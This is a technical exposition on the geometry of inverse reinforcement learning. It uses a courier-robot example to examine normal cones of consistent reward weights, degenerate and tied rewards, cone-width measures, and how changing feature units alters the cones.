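The normal fan of the polytope is the collection of all its normal cones, including those of edges and larger faces. Hidajat (2026), in *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces*, uses it to study agents whose losses change from one episode to the next while the environment stays fixed. The cones in that paper point the opposite way because losses are minimised. A loss in the relative interior of a cone makes exactly the corresponding face optimal. Hidajat concludes that the size of a change in the losses is a poor guide to how much extra loss an agent incurs by keeping its old policy. The agent incurs none if the losses stay within one cone, however far they move, but a small step across a boundary can cause a large extra loss.

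An observer who sees the optimal policy learns which normal cone contains the weights, but not where in the cone they lie. The courier takes C under both (3, −1) and (3, 1), yet the much smaller change from (1.1, 1) to (1, 1.1) switches its choice from C to D.

### Why so few alternatives matter

An environment has |A|^|S| deterministic policies, and a normal cone imposes one inequality for each. Ng and Russell's condition has only |S|(|A| − 1). The earlier argument about value functions already established that the shorter list is enough. The flow equations add an identity that relates the two lists. Let π be the demonstrated policy, taking action a_s in state s, and let π′ be any other policy, with occupancy measure d′. Then

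μ(π) − μ(π′) = Σ d′(s, b) (μ(s, a_s) − μ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions b. As before, μ(s, b) is the vector of feature totals when the agent takes b in s and follows π afterwards. The identity comes from the cancellation used above, with the demonstrated policy's feature totals from each state in place of v. Hidajat uses a relative of it, the performance-difference lemma, which compares a policy with the optimal one.

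Each difference μ(s, a_s) − μ(s, b) is Ng and Russell's difference vector for a single deviation, and the factors d′(s, b) are non-negative. So the comparison with any policy is a non-negative combination of comparisons with single deviations.

Ng and Russell's deviation takes b in state s only once, whereas a competing policy π′ takes it at every visit. Both give the same half-space when π′ differs from π only in s and visits s. The sum then has at most one non-zero term, so the two difference vectors are multiples of each other, and the multiple is positive because π′ visits s.

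The shortlist also has a geometric meaning in the occupancy polytope. With three states and two actions in each, a randomised policy consists of three probabilities, so the policies form a cube with the eight deterministic ones at the corners. Moving along an edge changes the action in one state. Müller and Montúfar prove that if every policy visits every state, the occupancy polytope has the same pattern of corners, edges and faces as the polytope of policies. In this example it is a distorted cube, in which each corner has three neighbours and the four policies that differ from it in two or three states lie across a diagonal.

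With more states and actions, each corner has |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours, which equals the dimension of the polytope. None of the inequalities is redundant for unrestricted rewards on state-action pairs, because a cone of that dimension needs at least that many facets once its lineality space is set aside.

Ordinary planning algorithms rely on the same structure. The simplex method solves a linear program by moving from corner to corner along edges. According to *The Complexity of the Simplex Method* (2014), each step changes the policy's action in one state when the method is applied to the linear program of a Markov decision process and starts from a suitable corner. The method chooses each step using the gain from that single change.

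### What the map to features changes

The single-deviation inequalities are still sufficient after the map from occupancy measures to features, because the identity above is already about feature vectors, but some may become redundant. In the plane, a cone narrower than 180° has two edges, so at most two inequalities can matter, as with the courier. With three or more features there is no such limit, because a cone can have any number of sides, as a pyramid can.

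Neighbours in the occupancy polytope also may not be neighbours in the feature-expectation polytope. In the four-dimensional simplex, every pair of routes is joined by an edge, but in the polygon, A and C are joined by a diagonal, and E lies inside.

Conversely, neighbouring corners in feature space can differ in more than one state. This happens when changes in two states shift the feature expectations in exactly the same direction. Each change alone leads to a point part of the way along the edge, and the two together lead to the far corner. Li and colleagues show that if every state is a possible start, neighbouring corners differ in only one state for almost all transition probabilities and objective values.

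They use this to find all the policies that are best for some positive weighting of the objectives. Their algorithm solves an ordinary planning problem once, then moves from corner to corner, each time examining only the policies that differ from the current one in a single state. In one of their examples, with five states and five actions, each of the 3,125 deterministic policies has 20 such neighbours. But "almost all" excludes many textbook environments. For example, the theorem doesn't apply to a grid with deterministic moves and only two colours of cell, where coincidences can be common. The single-deviation inequalities still give the right cone, because they are sufficient regardless of which corners are neighbours.

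### Optimal from the start or optimal everywhere

The point μ(π) is an average over the starting states, so its normal cone contains the weights under which π is optimal on average over those states. Ng and Russell's condition is stricter because it requires π to be optimal from every state. Their cone lies inside the normal cone, since a policy that is optimal from every state is also optimal on average over the starting states.

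The two cones coincide if the demonstrated policy visits every state. Suppose the policy is optimal from the start, but under the same weights it would gain by switching to action b in some state s. Let π′ make that switch at every visit. The two policies behave identically until they first reach s, so π′ reaches s too. By the identity, π′ then has a higher return from the start, which contradicts the demonstrated policy's optimality.

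Müller and Montúfar's result on neighbours requires every policy to visit every state. This holds if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, or if every transition has a positive probability.

Without such a guarantee, the gap can be large. Suppose routes B and D start along the same road, which has no parcels or park and leads to a junction. At the depot, the robot can choose A, C, E or the road to the junction, where it can then choose B or D. The demonstrated policy chooses C at the depot and B at the junction, although a robot following it from the depot never reaches the junction.

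From the depot the robot has the same five options as before, so the normal cone at C still spans 71.6°. Optimality at the junction also requires B to be at least as good as D, which means w₁ ≥ 4w₂. Ng and Russell's cone therefore runs from (2, −1) to (4, 1), a span of 40.6°. The weights (3, 2) lie inside the normal cone but outside Ng and Russell's. Under these weights C returns 16, more than any other route from the depot, but a robot at the junction would get 14 by turning towards D and 9 by turning towards B.

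In this version, D also cannot be reached by a single change to the demonstrated policy, because the robot has to act differently at both the depot and the junction to take it. Yet the comparison of C with D sets one edge of the normal cone.

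## Weights in the cone that explain nothing or too little

Suppose the dispatcher buys a second robot and wants it to behave like the first. The observer could pick any vector from the cone at C and program the new robot to maximise its return under those weights. With (1, 0), the new robot takes C, because C returns 4 and the next best route, B, returns 3. With (1, 1) it may take D instead, and with (0, 0) it may take any route at all. All three vectors are in the cone because a policy that ties for the highest return still counts as optimal.

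### The zero reward

No comparison of policies can exclude w = 0, because zero satisfies every inequality of the form w·v ≥ 0. To exclude it, the observer needs a constraint that zero violates, such as the strict inequality w·v > 0 or a bound like w·v ≥ 1.

Another option is to fix the length of w at 1. This rules out the zero vector but keeps every direction in the cone, because any other vector can be rescaled to length 1. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, instead allow any length up to 1, which gives the cone a finite volume but does not rule out zero.

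Fixing the size of the reward still allows rewards that are as uninformative as the zero reward. Kim and colleagues require the rewards of all state-action pairs to be non-negative and sum to 1. This excludes the zero reward but allows the reward that gives every pair the same value, under which all policies earn the same amount. They warn that a linear-programming solver may return such a reward, depending on its objective and how it breaks ties.

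### Neutral directions and constant rewards

The weights under which all policies earn the same return make up the lineality space:

L = { w : w·(μ(π) − μ(π′)) = 0 for all policies π and π′ }.

L consists of the weight vectors orthogonal to every difference in feature expectations between policies. If u is in L, so is −u, and the cone contains the whole line through them. The cone contains no other lines through the origin, because if u and −u are both in the cone, then under u the demonstrated policy is at least as good as every alternative and also at least as bad, so all policies tie and u is in L.

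If the courier's observer added a third feature that equals 1 on every route, such as a count of trips, its weight would change every return by the same amount. The weight could therefore take any value without affecting which routes are optimal. The cone at C would become an infinite wedge, with the old slice as its cross-section.

A constant reward c has the same effect in a process that never ends, because every policy collects c at every step, for a return of c/(1 − γ). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) lists constant rewards among the trivial solutions of the inverse problem. Constant rewards appear in the cone only if the features can express them. For example, if every cell of a grid has exactly one colour and there is one feature per colour, setting all the weights equal gives a constant reward.

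When episodes can end at different times, a constant reward c can affect which policy is optimal. An episode that visits T states returns c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), so a positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones. Brown and Niekum's six-cell grid has a terminal cell, and zero is the only constant reward in its cone. At −1 per cell, starting from the top right, the shortcut through the grey cell returns −2.71 and the detour returns −4.10, so the agent would take the shortcut. At +1 per cell, the agent would avoid the terminal cell forever and collect 10.

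(Some models represent the end of an episode as an extra state that the agent never leaves. A constant reward is then neutral if it also pays c in that state, but the usual convention is to pay nothing there.)

Neutral rewards need not be constant either. Suppose a robot alternates between depots and roads, with many of each to choose from, and γ = 0.9. The reward is 0.9 at every depot and −1 on every road. From a depot, the next road's −1 is discounted to −0.9, which cancels the depot's 0.9, so every policy that starts at a depot returns zero. Cao and colleagues give the general construction, a case of potential shaping, which works whenever one set of states always leads into a second set that the agent can't enter from anywhere else.

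Such directions depend on how the environment's states are connected. Constant rewards are the only state rewards that are neutral in every environment that never ends. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that two reward functions on states lead to the same optimal policies in all tasks if and only if they differ by a constant. It suggests removing this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one reference state at 0.

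### Ties on the boundary

The weights (1, 1) are on the edge of the courier's cone, where C and D tie. A planner that uses these weights may break the tie towards D. If the true weights are (1, 0), it then gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get from C. If the true weights are (3, −1), it gets 2 instead of 10.

A linear-programming solver can return a weight vector on the cone's boundary, even though a vector drawn at random from the cone lands there with probability zero. If the observer limits each weight to the range from −1 to 1, what remains of the courier's cone is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −½). The simplex method returns one of these corners, and all three are bad choices because the first makes every route tie, the second ties C with D, and the third ties C with B.

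The choice of objective can stop the solver from returning some of these corners. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) proposes maximising the difference in return between the expert and a deliberately poor policy, such as one that acts uniformly at random. This excludes the zero reward whenever some consistent reward makes the expert better than the poor policy, but it doesn't exclude every tie. A robot that picks one of the five routes at random averages 2.2 parcels and 1.6 stretches of park, so its return is 1.8w₁ + 0.4w₂ below that of C. Over the triangle, this difference is largest at (1, 1), so the solver returns weights that tie C with D. If the observer instead limits the sum of the weights' absolute values to at most 1, the solver returns (1, 0), which is safe.

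Ng and Russell's idea of maximising the margin over the next best action works better here. When each weight is limited to between −1 and 1, it selects the weights (1, ¼), under which C returns 4.5 and the next best, B and D, each return 3.

### Does any non-constant reward in the cone suffice?

Brown and Niekum's Proposition 1 implies that ties don't matter. The proposition concerns policy loss, which is the return an agent gives up, measured by the true weights w\*, when it plans with other weights w:

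Loss(w\*, w) = w\*·(μ(π\*) − μ(π̂)).

Here π\* is the demonstrated policy, which is optimal under w\*, and π̂ is an optimal policy under w. According to the proposition, the loss is zero for every w in the cone of π\* if the reward w·φ(s) is not the same in all states.

Brown and Niekum write that the claim follows directly from the definition of the cone, and they offer no separate proof. But the definition only guarantees that π\* is optimal under w, while the loss depends on π̂, which may be a different policy. If π\* is the only optimal policy under w, π̂ is the same policy and the loss is zero. If another policy ties with π\* under w, the definition allows the planner to choose that policy instead.

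The courier example shows that the claim is false for boundary weights. If the end of each route is a state whose features are the route's two counts, the reward under (1, 1) is 0 at the depot and 6 at the end of route C. This reward isn't constant, yet the loss under (1, 0) can be 2. Brown and Niekum require a discount factor below 1, which would shrink all these numbers in proportion. They also assume that an optimal policy that randomises gives equal probability to all optimal actions. A robot that does so takes C and D half the time each, which only reduces the loss to 1.

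Their own grid provides another counterexample. Weights of 0 on white and −1 on grey satisfy both of its constraints. Under these weights, an agent in the top right cell can bump into the wall forever without penalty. If the true weights are −1 on white and −3 on grey, this behaviour has a return of −10, while the demonstrated detour has a return of −4.10.

Ruling out constant rewards therefore doesn't help with the boundary. It also leaves in some neutral rewards, such as the payments and charges for depots and roads, which are not constant.

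The mistake seems to have done little harm in Brown and Niekum's experiments on random grids, where the average loss was 0.001. Their learner searches for the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely, under a model in which tied actions are equally probable. A two-way tie gives the demonstrated action a probability of only one half, so the search tends to favor rewards without such ties.

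Brown and Niekum later corrected the claim in effect, though without naming it. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), which Niekum co-wrote, observes that weights on the boundary are consistent with a policy but can also make other policies optimal that the human would reject. Under its stricter test, a robot's reward passes only if every policy that is optimal under it is also optimal under the human's reward. For a human with weights (1, 0), the weights that pass are the courier's cone without its two edges. For a human with weights (1, 1), who is happy with either C or D, they are all the weights with w₁ + 2w₂ > 0, which is half of the plane. The test is meant for checking a robot against known preferences, so an observer who has seen only the choice of C and doesn't know the true weights can't apply it directly.

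### The relative interior

The observer can avoid harmful ties without knowing the true weights by choosing w from the relative interior of the cone of consistent weights, which is the cone without its boundary. Planning with such a w causes no loss. If the cone is a single ray, its relative interior is the whole ray except the origin.

To see why, let π̂ be any policy that ties with the demonstrated policy π\* under w, and let v = μ(π\*) − μ(π̂), so that w·v = 0. Suppose some other consistent vector w′ breaks the tie, so w′·v > 0. Take a short step from w directly away from w′. The resulting vector has a negative product with v, so π̂ has a higher return than π\* under it, and it lies outside the cone. But w is in the relative interior, so a short enough step in that direction stays inside the cone. This is a contradiction, so no consistent vector breaks the tie. The true weights are consistent,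 so π̂ is as good as π\* under them.

Replacing "non-constant" with "relative interior" makes Proposition 1 true and removes the need for an exception for the zero reward. Zero is in the relative interior only when the cone is a linear subspace, as it is for route E. Every policy then ties under the true weights as well, so any policy the planner picks is optimal. Kim and colleagues prove a matching lemma for rewards on state-action pairs.

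Weights in the relative interior can still leave ties that no consistent weights can break. If two paths across a grid pass through the same colours in the same order, they have the same feature totals and tie under all weights. An observer who required every inequality to be strict would then find no solution, even though the two paths are equally good.

An assumption about the agent can also exclude the boundary. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers policies that give some probability to every optimal action. If the courier is known to behave this way and always takes C, then D can't be tied with C, and the inequalities become strict. The assumption is strong, but the consequences are mild if it is wrong. If the true weights are (1, 1), so that C and D are tied, and the courier always takes C anyway, the observer will wrongly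 exclude (1, 1). But a planner using any of the remaining weights will take C, which is still optimal under the true weights.

### When a strict preference is possible

For some policies, every consistent reward involves a tie. Komanduru and Honorio worked out when this happens for rewards on states. Recall that F_ai lists the changes in expected discounted visits when the agent chooses its usual action a1 in state i instead of a, and that a reward R is consistent if F_ai·R ≥ 0 for every such comparison. They treat each F_ai as a point in n-dimensional space and assume that none of these points is the origin. Their results are:

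- A non-zero reward makes the policy optimal if and only if some hyperplane through the origin has all the points F_ai on one side of it or on the hyperplane itself.
- A reward makes the policy strictly optimal, with no ties, if and only if some hyperplane through the origin has all the points strictly on one side.

The reward is a vector perpendicular to the hyperplane, facing the side where the points lie. Which case applies depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex set containing them.

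| Position of the origin | Non-zero rewards under which the policy is optimal |
|---|---|
| Inside the hull | None |
| On the boundary of the hull | At least one, but always with a tie |
| Outside the hull | Infinitely many, even ignoring scale, some of them without ties |

The courier example illustrates all three positions of the origin for feature weights. The origin is outside the hull of the difference vectors for route C and inside it for route E. It would be on the boundary for a sixth route halfway between B and C, with an average of 3.5 parcels and one stretch of park.

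In Komanduru and Honorio's setting, however, the case in the first row of the table can't occur. The process never ends, so a non-zero constant reward makes every policy optimal. Geometrically, the entries of each F_ai sum to zero, so all the points lie in one hyperplane and their hull has no interior. The condition for a non-zero reward is therefore always met and gives no information about the policy.

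A more useful test is whether the origin is in the relative interior of this flat hull. If it is, every consistent R is neutral. This is because some mixture of all the points, each with a positive share, equals zero. For a consistent R, the same mixture of the products F_ai·R is also zero, and since none of these products is negative, each must be zero. For example, suppose the agent has a choice in only one state, where action 1 leads to X or Y with equal probability, action 2 leads to X, and action 3 leads to Y. A policy that takes action 1 is optimal only if X and Y have the same value, and then all three actions tie.

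When the origin is outside the hull, Komanduru and Honorio measure the available margin with a number β. A problem is β-strictly separable if some reward R\*, with absolute values summing to 1, satisfies

F_ai·R\* ≥ β > 0 for every state i and every action a other than a1.

One method chooses the reward R with the smallest sum of absolute values, subject to F_ai·R ≥ 1 for every comparison. This constraint excludes the zero reward and all ties. Ng and Russell's objective instead adds up the margins across states, so a large margin in one state can compensate for a tie in another.

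The observer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities and, from them, the points F_ai. Komanduru and Honorio prove that if every entry of the estimated F_ai is within β/2 of its true value, the reward they compute from the estimates makes the policy optimal in the true environment. If the largest error is exactly β/2, their guarantee still allows ties. If no error exceeds β/3, every true margin F_ai·R is at least ½. The number of samples they need grows in proportion to 1/β², so halving β quadruples it.

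When the origin is on the boundary of the hull, no finite sample is enough to confirm this. Even a tiny error in the estimates can put the origin outside the hull, so that a strict preference seems possible, or inside it, so that only neutral rewards seem to fit.

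## How the width of the cone is measured

Any weights from the relative interior of the courier's cone will make a second robot take route C. The observer still doesn't know the first robot's actual weights, and the remaining uncertainty depends on the width of the cone. With two features, the width is the angle between the cone's two edges, which is 71.6° for route C. With three or more features, there are several ways to measure width, and they can give different answers about which of two cones is wider.

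### Dimension, angle and share

The crudest measure of the cone's width is its dimension. This distinguishes route C, whose cone is two-dimensional, from a coin toss between B and C, whose cone is one-dimensional, but not from route A, whose cone is 45° wider than C's.

The largest angle between two members of the cone bounds how far the direction of a chosen weight vector can be from the truth. It depends only on the two most distant directions, so a single neutral direction can make it uninformative. When the courier's observer added a count of trips as a third feature, the cone became a wedge containing a whole line, so its largest angle is 180°, although the observer knows as much about parcels and park as before.

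The angular share is the fraction of all weight directions on the unit sphere that lie in the cone. For route C it is 71.6/360, or 19.9%. Adding the trip count doesn't change the share, because the wedge cuts the sphere like a segment of an orange, with the same 71.6° angle at its inner edge. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses the surface area left on the sphere to judge how informative a demonstration is.

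A cone's share of the sphere is harder to interpret when there are many features. Suppose a policy shows only that every weight is non-negative. Each sign constraint halves the share, so with k features the share is 1/2^k. For the 24 features of the helicopter project, that is one part in 16.8 million. The observer still can't tell whether any one feature matters a thousand times more than another or not at all, even though the share is so small.

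| Cone | Dimension | Largest angle | Angular share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route C | 2 | 71.6° | 19.9% |
| Route C with the trip count added | 3 | 180° | 19.9% |
| Coin toss between B and C | 1 | 0° | 0 |
| 24 features, all weights non-negative | 24 | 90° | 0.000006% |

The share also depends on the units of the features, and it gives no hint of which trade-offs are still open.

### Volume in a ball or a box

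Larian and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to 1, so the volume of a cone is its angular share multiplied by the volume of a ball of radius 1. For route C, this is 0.62. The ball's volume is 3.14 in two dimensions, 5.26 in five and 0.026 in twenty, so it makes little sense to compare cone volumes between problems with different numbers of features. Dividing a cone's volume by the ball's volume gives the share again.

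Others use a box, with each weight between −1 and 1. A square reaches 1.41 times as far towards its corners as along its axes, so diagonal directions count for more. For the courier this is enough to hide a difference:

| Route | Share of the circle | Share of the box |
|---|---|---|
| A | 32.4% | 31.25% |
| B | 17.6% | 18.75% |
| C | 19.9% | 18.75% |
| D | 30.1% | 31.25% |

On the circle, C has a wider cone than B, but in the box they are equal.

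Another proposal is to measure how spread out the consistent rewards are. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Baheri's version, which uses the Wasserstein metric. This metric compares two distributions by how far mass must move, at minimum, to turn one into the other. According to the survey, the result depends on how the rewards are represented, and reward shaping changes it unless the representation treats shaped rewards as equivalent. Without that equivalence, two rewards can be far apart even though they rank all policies identically.

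### The average share

The normal cones of the polytope's corners tile the space of weights, so their shares add up to 1. If there are N corners, the mean share is 1/N, whatever the polytope's shape. The courier's polygon has four corners (route E isn't one), so the mean share is 25%, and route C's share is somewhat below that.

Every corner comes from a deterministic policy, so N can't exceed the number of deterministic policies. In Li and colleagues' example with 3,125 policies, the mean share is at least 0.03%, and larger if some of the policies aren't corners.

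An observer should expect to face a cone wider than this mean. If the true weights point in a uniformly random direction, they land in a cone with probability equal to its share, so wide cones come up more often. Writing p_i for the share of corner i, the expected share is

Σ p_i · p_i = Σ p_i² = 1/N + Σ (p_i − 1/N)².

The last sum is zero only if all the cones are equally wide. For the courier, the four squares add up to 26.6%, slightly more than 25%.

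The uniform assumption is strange for a courier, because it gives a probability of 32% to route A, on which the robot delivers nothing. If the observer knows in advance that the robot values parcels, only the half of the circle with w₁ > 0 is possible. The cone at C lies entirely in that half and takes up 39.8% of it. The cone is as wide as before, but seeing the robot choose C now rules out a smaller fraction of the weights the observer thought possible.

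### Estimating the volume by sampling

The observer can read the share off a drawing when there are two features, but needs an algorithm when there are eight or ten. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, wanted a program that would choose the most informative demonstrations for a learner, so they needed to quantify the learner's remaining uncertainty. They chose volume as the measure, while noting that others were possible.

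Their estimate is simple. Draw a large number of weight vectors uniformly from a box and count those that satisfy every inequality the demonstrations have produced so far. The fraction that pass estimates the cone's share of the box. With 10,000 draws for route C, about 1,875 should pass, with a typical error of about 40. The program adds whichever demonstration lowers this fraction most, and then repeats the process. (Cakmak and Lopes put a minus sign in front of the fraction so that higher scores are better.)

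Volume suits this greedy procedure because it has diminishing returns. A demonstration can only remove weight vectors that are still there, so it never removes more by coming later. Cakmak and Lopes use this to derive a guarantee, but they state it incorrectly. They write that the greedy selection scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. Their scores are negative, so if the best selection left 10% of the box, the greedy one would have to leave at most 6.3%, which would make it better than the best. The theorem they cite does apply to the fraction of the box removed, so the greedy selection removes at least 63% of what the best selection of the same size would. If the best selection removes 99% of the box, the greedy one could still leave about 37%.

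The estimate also gets worse as features are added. Cakmak and Lopes tested it on maps with three features, where sampling works well. Brown and Niekum note that computing the volume exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for that. Simple sampling fails in high dimensions because almost every draw misses the cone. With the 24 non-negative weights again, ten million draws, the most Brown and Niekum tried, would produce 0.6 hits on average, and more often than not none at all. The program would then report that no uncertainty is left when the learner knows only the signs of the weights. In Brown and Niekum's experiments, a teacher relying on this estimate stopped too early.

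Hit-and-run sampling, which Brown and Niekum consider, is a better method. At each step it picks a random line through the current point, then jumps to a random point on the part of that line inside the set. A program can use it to impose the constraints one at a time, estimate what fraction of the remaining set satisfies each, and multiply the fractions. In the example, there are 24 factors of one half, each easy to estimate. However, the sampler must take many steps, and the set must have an interior.

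### Zero volume with weights still unknown

A cone can lack an interior even when the demonstrations are perfect. If two actions tie for best in some state and the learner sees both, comparing them gives an equation instead of an inequality. The cone then lies in a subspace with one fewer dimension, so its volume is zero.

If the courier sometimes takes B and sometimes C, the two routes tie and the cone has zero volume. With two features, zero fairly describes what is left to learn, because one equation determines the weights up to scale. If we add a third feature, level crossings, and put one crossing each on routes D and E, the tie between B and C still means that w₁ = −2w₂. The comparison with E adds w₃ ≤ 2w₁, and the other comparisons then add only w₁ ≥ 0. The consistent weights form a flat fan spanning 151°, from (2, −1, 4) to (0, 0, −1). The fan has zero volume, even though the observer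 doesn't know whether the courier likes or dislikes level crossings.

Brown and Niekum show the same failure in a grid with red and grey cells. Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm stopped and reported zero uncertainty, although its demonstrations contained no evidence about how red compares with grey. Choosing demonstrations by this measure makes the failure more likely. Once a demonstration includes a state with two optimal actions, the next demonstration with the best score will show the other action in that state, because that brings the volume to zero fastest.

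One fix is to find the cone's dimension first, then measure its share of the subspace it spans. The fan of courier weights would have dimension two and a share of 42%. Brown and Niekum instead stopped using volume and selected demonstrations by the constraints each one adds.

### Averaging over the cone

Summarising the cone by an average member also requires a measure, because the average is undefined until every region of the cone has a weight. If all directions count equally, the average direction for route C bisects the angle between the edges and is proportional to (1, 0.16), so a stretch of park is worth 0.16 of a parcel. If all points in the box count equally, the average is the centroid of a triangle and its direction is (1, 0.25), so a stretch of park is worth 0.25 of a parcel.

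Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study this choice for rewards on state-action pairs. They look for a policy with the smallest average loss over all consistent rewards, where loss is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return. The policy doesn't affect the best achievable return, and because returns are linear in rewards, the average of its own return is its return under the average reward, which they call the centroid. The policy with the smallest average loss is therefore the optimal policy for the centroid. But the set of consistent rewards is unbounded, so an average that weights all of it equally diverges.

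The usual remedy is again the box, with every reward between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli object that the box favours some policies over others. In their example, an agent in state 1 can stay there or move to state 2, where it has two actions, both of which keep it in state 2. There are four deterministic policies. As γ approaches 1, the reward for the single step of moving stops mattering, and the agent does best by repeatedly collecting the highest of the three rewards it can repeat. If the rewards are drawn uniformly, the reward for staying in state 1 is the highest with probability 1/3. The two policies that stay are therefore each optimal in 1/6 of the box, and the two that move are each optimal in 1/3.

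Moving is more often optimal because state 2 offers two chances of a high reward. Replacing the box with a ball gives the same fractions, because the argument depends only on the three rewards being interchangeable. Whether this difference between the fractions is a bias depends on what the observer wants. Lazzati and Metelli want a measure that carries no information about which policy the expert will demonstrate, and the box doesn't meet that standard in this environment. They also prove that the box meets it on average if the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random.

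Their replacement uses the formula for consistent rewards given earlier, r(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − c(s, a), with penalties c ≥ 0 on the actions the policy doesn't take. They bound v and c instead of r. The map from v and c to r stretches volumes by a factor that differs between policies, so they scale the bound on v to cancel that factor, which gives every deterministic policy the same volume.

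If the expert visits every state, the centroid under this measure is, after rescaling, 1 for the expert's action in each state and 0 for all others. This is because the values v are as often positive as negative, so they average to zero, while the penalties average to the same positive number for every action the expert rejects. In states the expert never visits, each of the |A| actions is equally likely to be the unpenalised one, so the centroid is 1/|A| for every action. The centroid does not depend on the transition probabilities, so a learner can estimate this reward from recorded demonstrations alone.

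The centroid therefore rewards copying the expert. In the courier example, it would assign 1 to route C and 0 to the other four routes, so if C were closed, the robot would be indifferent between delivering three parcels and delivering none. No weights on parcels and park can express such a reward, so an observer who trusts the features has good reason to average over w instead.

If all deterministic policies have equally large sets of consistent rewards under this measure, we can't use it to compare how much different policies reveal about the reward. The measure also changes with the environment, although moving a wall, for example, presumably doesn't change an agent's preferences. Lazzati and Metelli treat it as a mathematical tool and don't claim that experts' rewards are distributed this way.

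### Width and loss

Planning with any weights from the relative interior causes no loss in the environment where the observer saw the policy, however wide the cone is. The width matters to someone who wants to know the weights themselves or use them in another environment.

If the observer has seen only part of the policy, some of the remaining weights may lead to different behaviour, so loss is possible even when the volume is small. In Brown and Niekum's grid of red and grey cells, the volume was zero, but the demonstrations never covered the starting state in the upper right, so the learner didn't know what to do there.

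Cakmak and Lopes's program stops when the volume falls below a threshold, but Brown and Niekum object that no single threshold works in every environment. For the courier, the volume would never fall to a threshold of 10% of the box, because 18.75% remains even when the policy is fully known. In an environment with many narrow cones, 10% of the box could contain the cones of hundreds of policies.

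The largest angle does better than volume in this respect, because it limits the loss. Let w\* be the true weights and ŵ the weights used for planning, both of length 1, with optimal feature expectations μ\* and μ̂. Since μ̂ is best under ŵ, the product ŵ·(μ\* − μ̂) is at most zero, and subtracting it can only increase the right-hand side:

Loss = w\*·(μ\* − μ̂) ≤ (w\* − ŵ)·(μ\* − μ̂) ≤ |w\* − ŵ| · |μ\* − μ̂|.

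Two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart, and |μ\* − μ̂| is at most the diameter of the polytope, which is 4.47 for the courier. The loss is at most the product of these two distances, so it is at most 0.39 if all the remaining candidates lie within 5° of each other. A flat set of candidates has zero volume but can still span 151°, which raises the bound to 8.66, nearly twice the highest return any route can give under weights of length 1.

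## How the choice of features changes the cone

The courier's cone at C spans 71.6° when the observer counts the park in stretches, but this angle depends on the unit. Suppose each stretch is a kilometre long and the observer switches to units of 100 metres. Route C then has a park count of 20, and the weight on each unit must be a tenth of the old weight to keep every route's return the same. The edges of the cone move from (2, −1) and (1, 1) to (2, −0.1) and (1, 0.1), and the angle between them shrinks to 8.6°. With units of ten kilometres, the edges are (2, −10) and (1, 10), and the angle grows to 163°. The robot takes the same route in all three cases, and the observer learns the same thing about its preferences.

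If the features leave out the park altogether, the observer cannot express a reward that penalises it, so some of the rewards that explain the robot's choice are lost.

### Rewriting the same features

Let φ′ = Aφ, where A is an invertible matrix with k rows and k columns. A diagonal A changes the units of the features, and any other A replaces them with mixtures. The new weights w′ give the same reward as the old ones if w′·Aφ(s) = w·φ(s) in every state. This holds if Aᵀw′ = w, so

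w′ = A^(−T) w,

where A^(−T) is the inverse of the transpose of A. Since the reward function is the same, a policy is optimal under w′ exactly when it is optimal under w. The new cone is therefore the image of the old one under A^(−T). *An Intersection Product for the Polytope Algebra* (2025) contains a more general form of this rule, which also covers the normal cones of a polytope's slices.

Feature expectations transform by A itself, so the polytope and its cones change in opposite ways. In units of 100 metres, the courier's polygon is ten times as tall. The angle at its corner C opens from 108.4° to 171.4°, and the cone closes by the same 63°. The other cones change too:

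| Route | Park in units of 100 m | Park in km | Park in units of 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92.9° | 116.6° | 168.7° |
| B | 87.1° | 63.4° | 11.3° |
| C | 8.6° | 71.6° | 163.0° |
| D | 171.4° | 108.4° | 17.0° |

By these angles, choosing C reveals more about the robot than choosing D would if the park feature is measured in kilometres, but less if it is measured in tens of kilometres.

Mixing the features gives the observer even more freedom, enough to turn any two-dimensional cone narrower than 180° into any other. For example, if the observer uses 2·parcels − park and parcels + park as the two features, the weights on them are (w₁ − w₂)/3 and (w₁ + 2w₂)/3. These are the coefficients from the earlier formula for the members of C's cone, so the cone is now the set of non-negative weight pairs, which spans 90°.

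### What survives a change of units

An invertible linear map preserves a cone's dimension, its number of sides, and containment between cones. So if one demonstration's cone lies inside another's, the first demonstration is at least as informative in any units. The map also sends the relative interior of a cone to the relative interior of its image, so the advice to choose weights from there doesn't depend on units either. Trade-offs still hold if the observer converts their units. For example, "a kilometre of park cancels out at most half a parcel" becomes "100 metres of park cancel out at most a twentieth of a parcel".

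Angles and angular shares do not survive, and neither does the share of a fixed box. If the observer keeps both weights between −1 and 1, route C's share of the box is 1.9% in units of 100 metres, 18.75% in kilometres and 46.25% in units of ten kilometres. (A method that penalises large weights also gives answers that depend on the units.)

The observer can avoid this by converting the box as well. In units of 100 metres, the original box limits the weight on the park to between −0.1 and 0.1, and C's share of the box is still 18.75%, because a linear map multiplies all areas by the same factor. A share is therefore meaningful if the observer has a reason from outside the demonstration for choosing the box, such as a belief about how much a courier could plausibly care about a kilometre of park.

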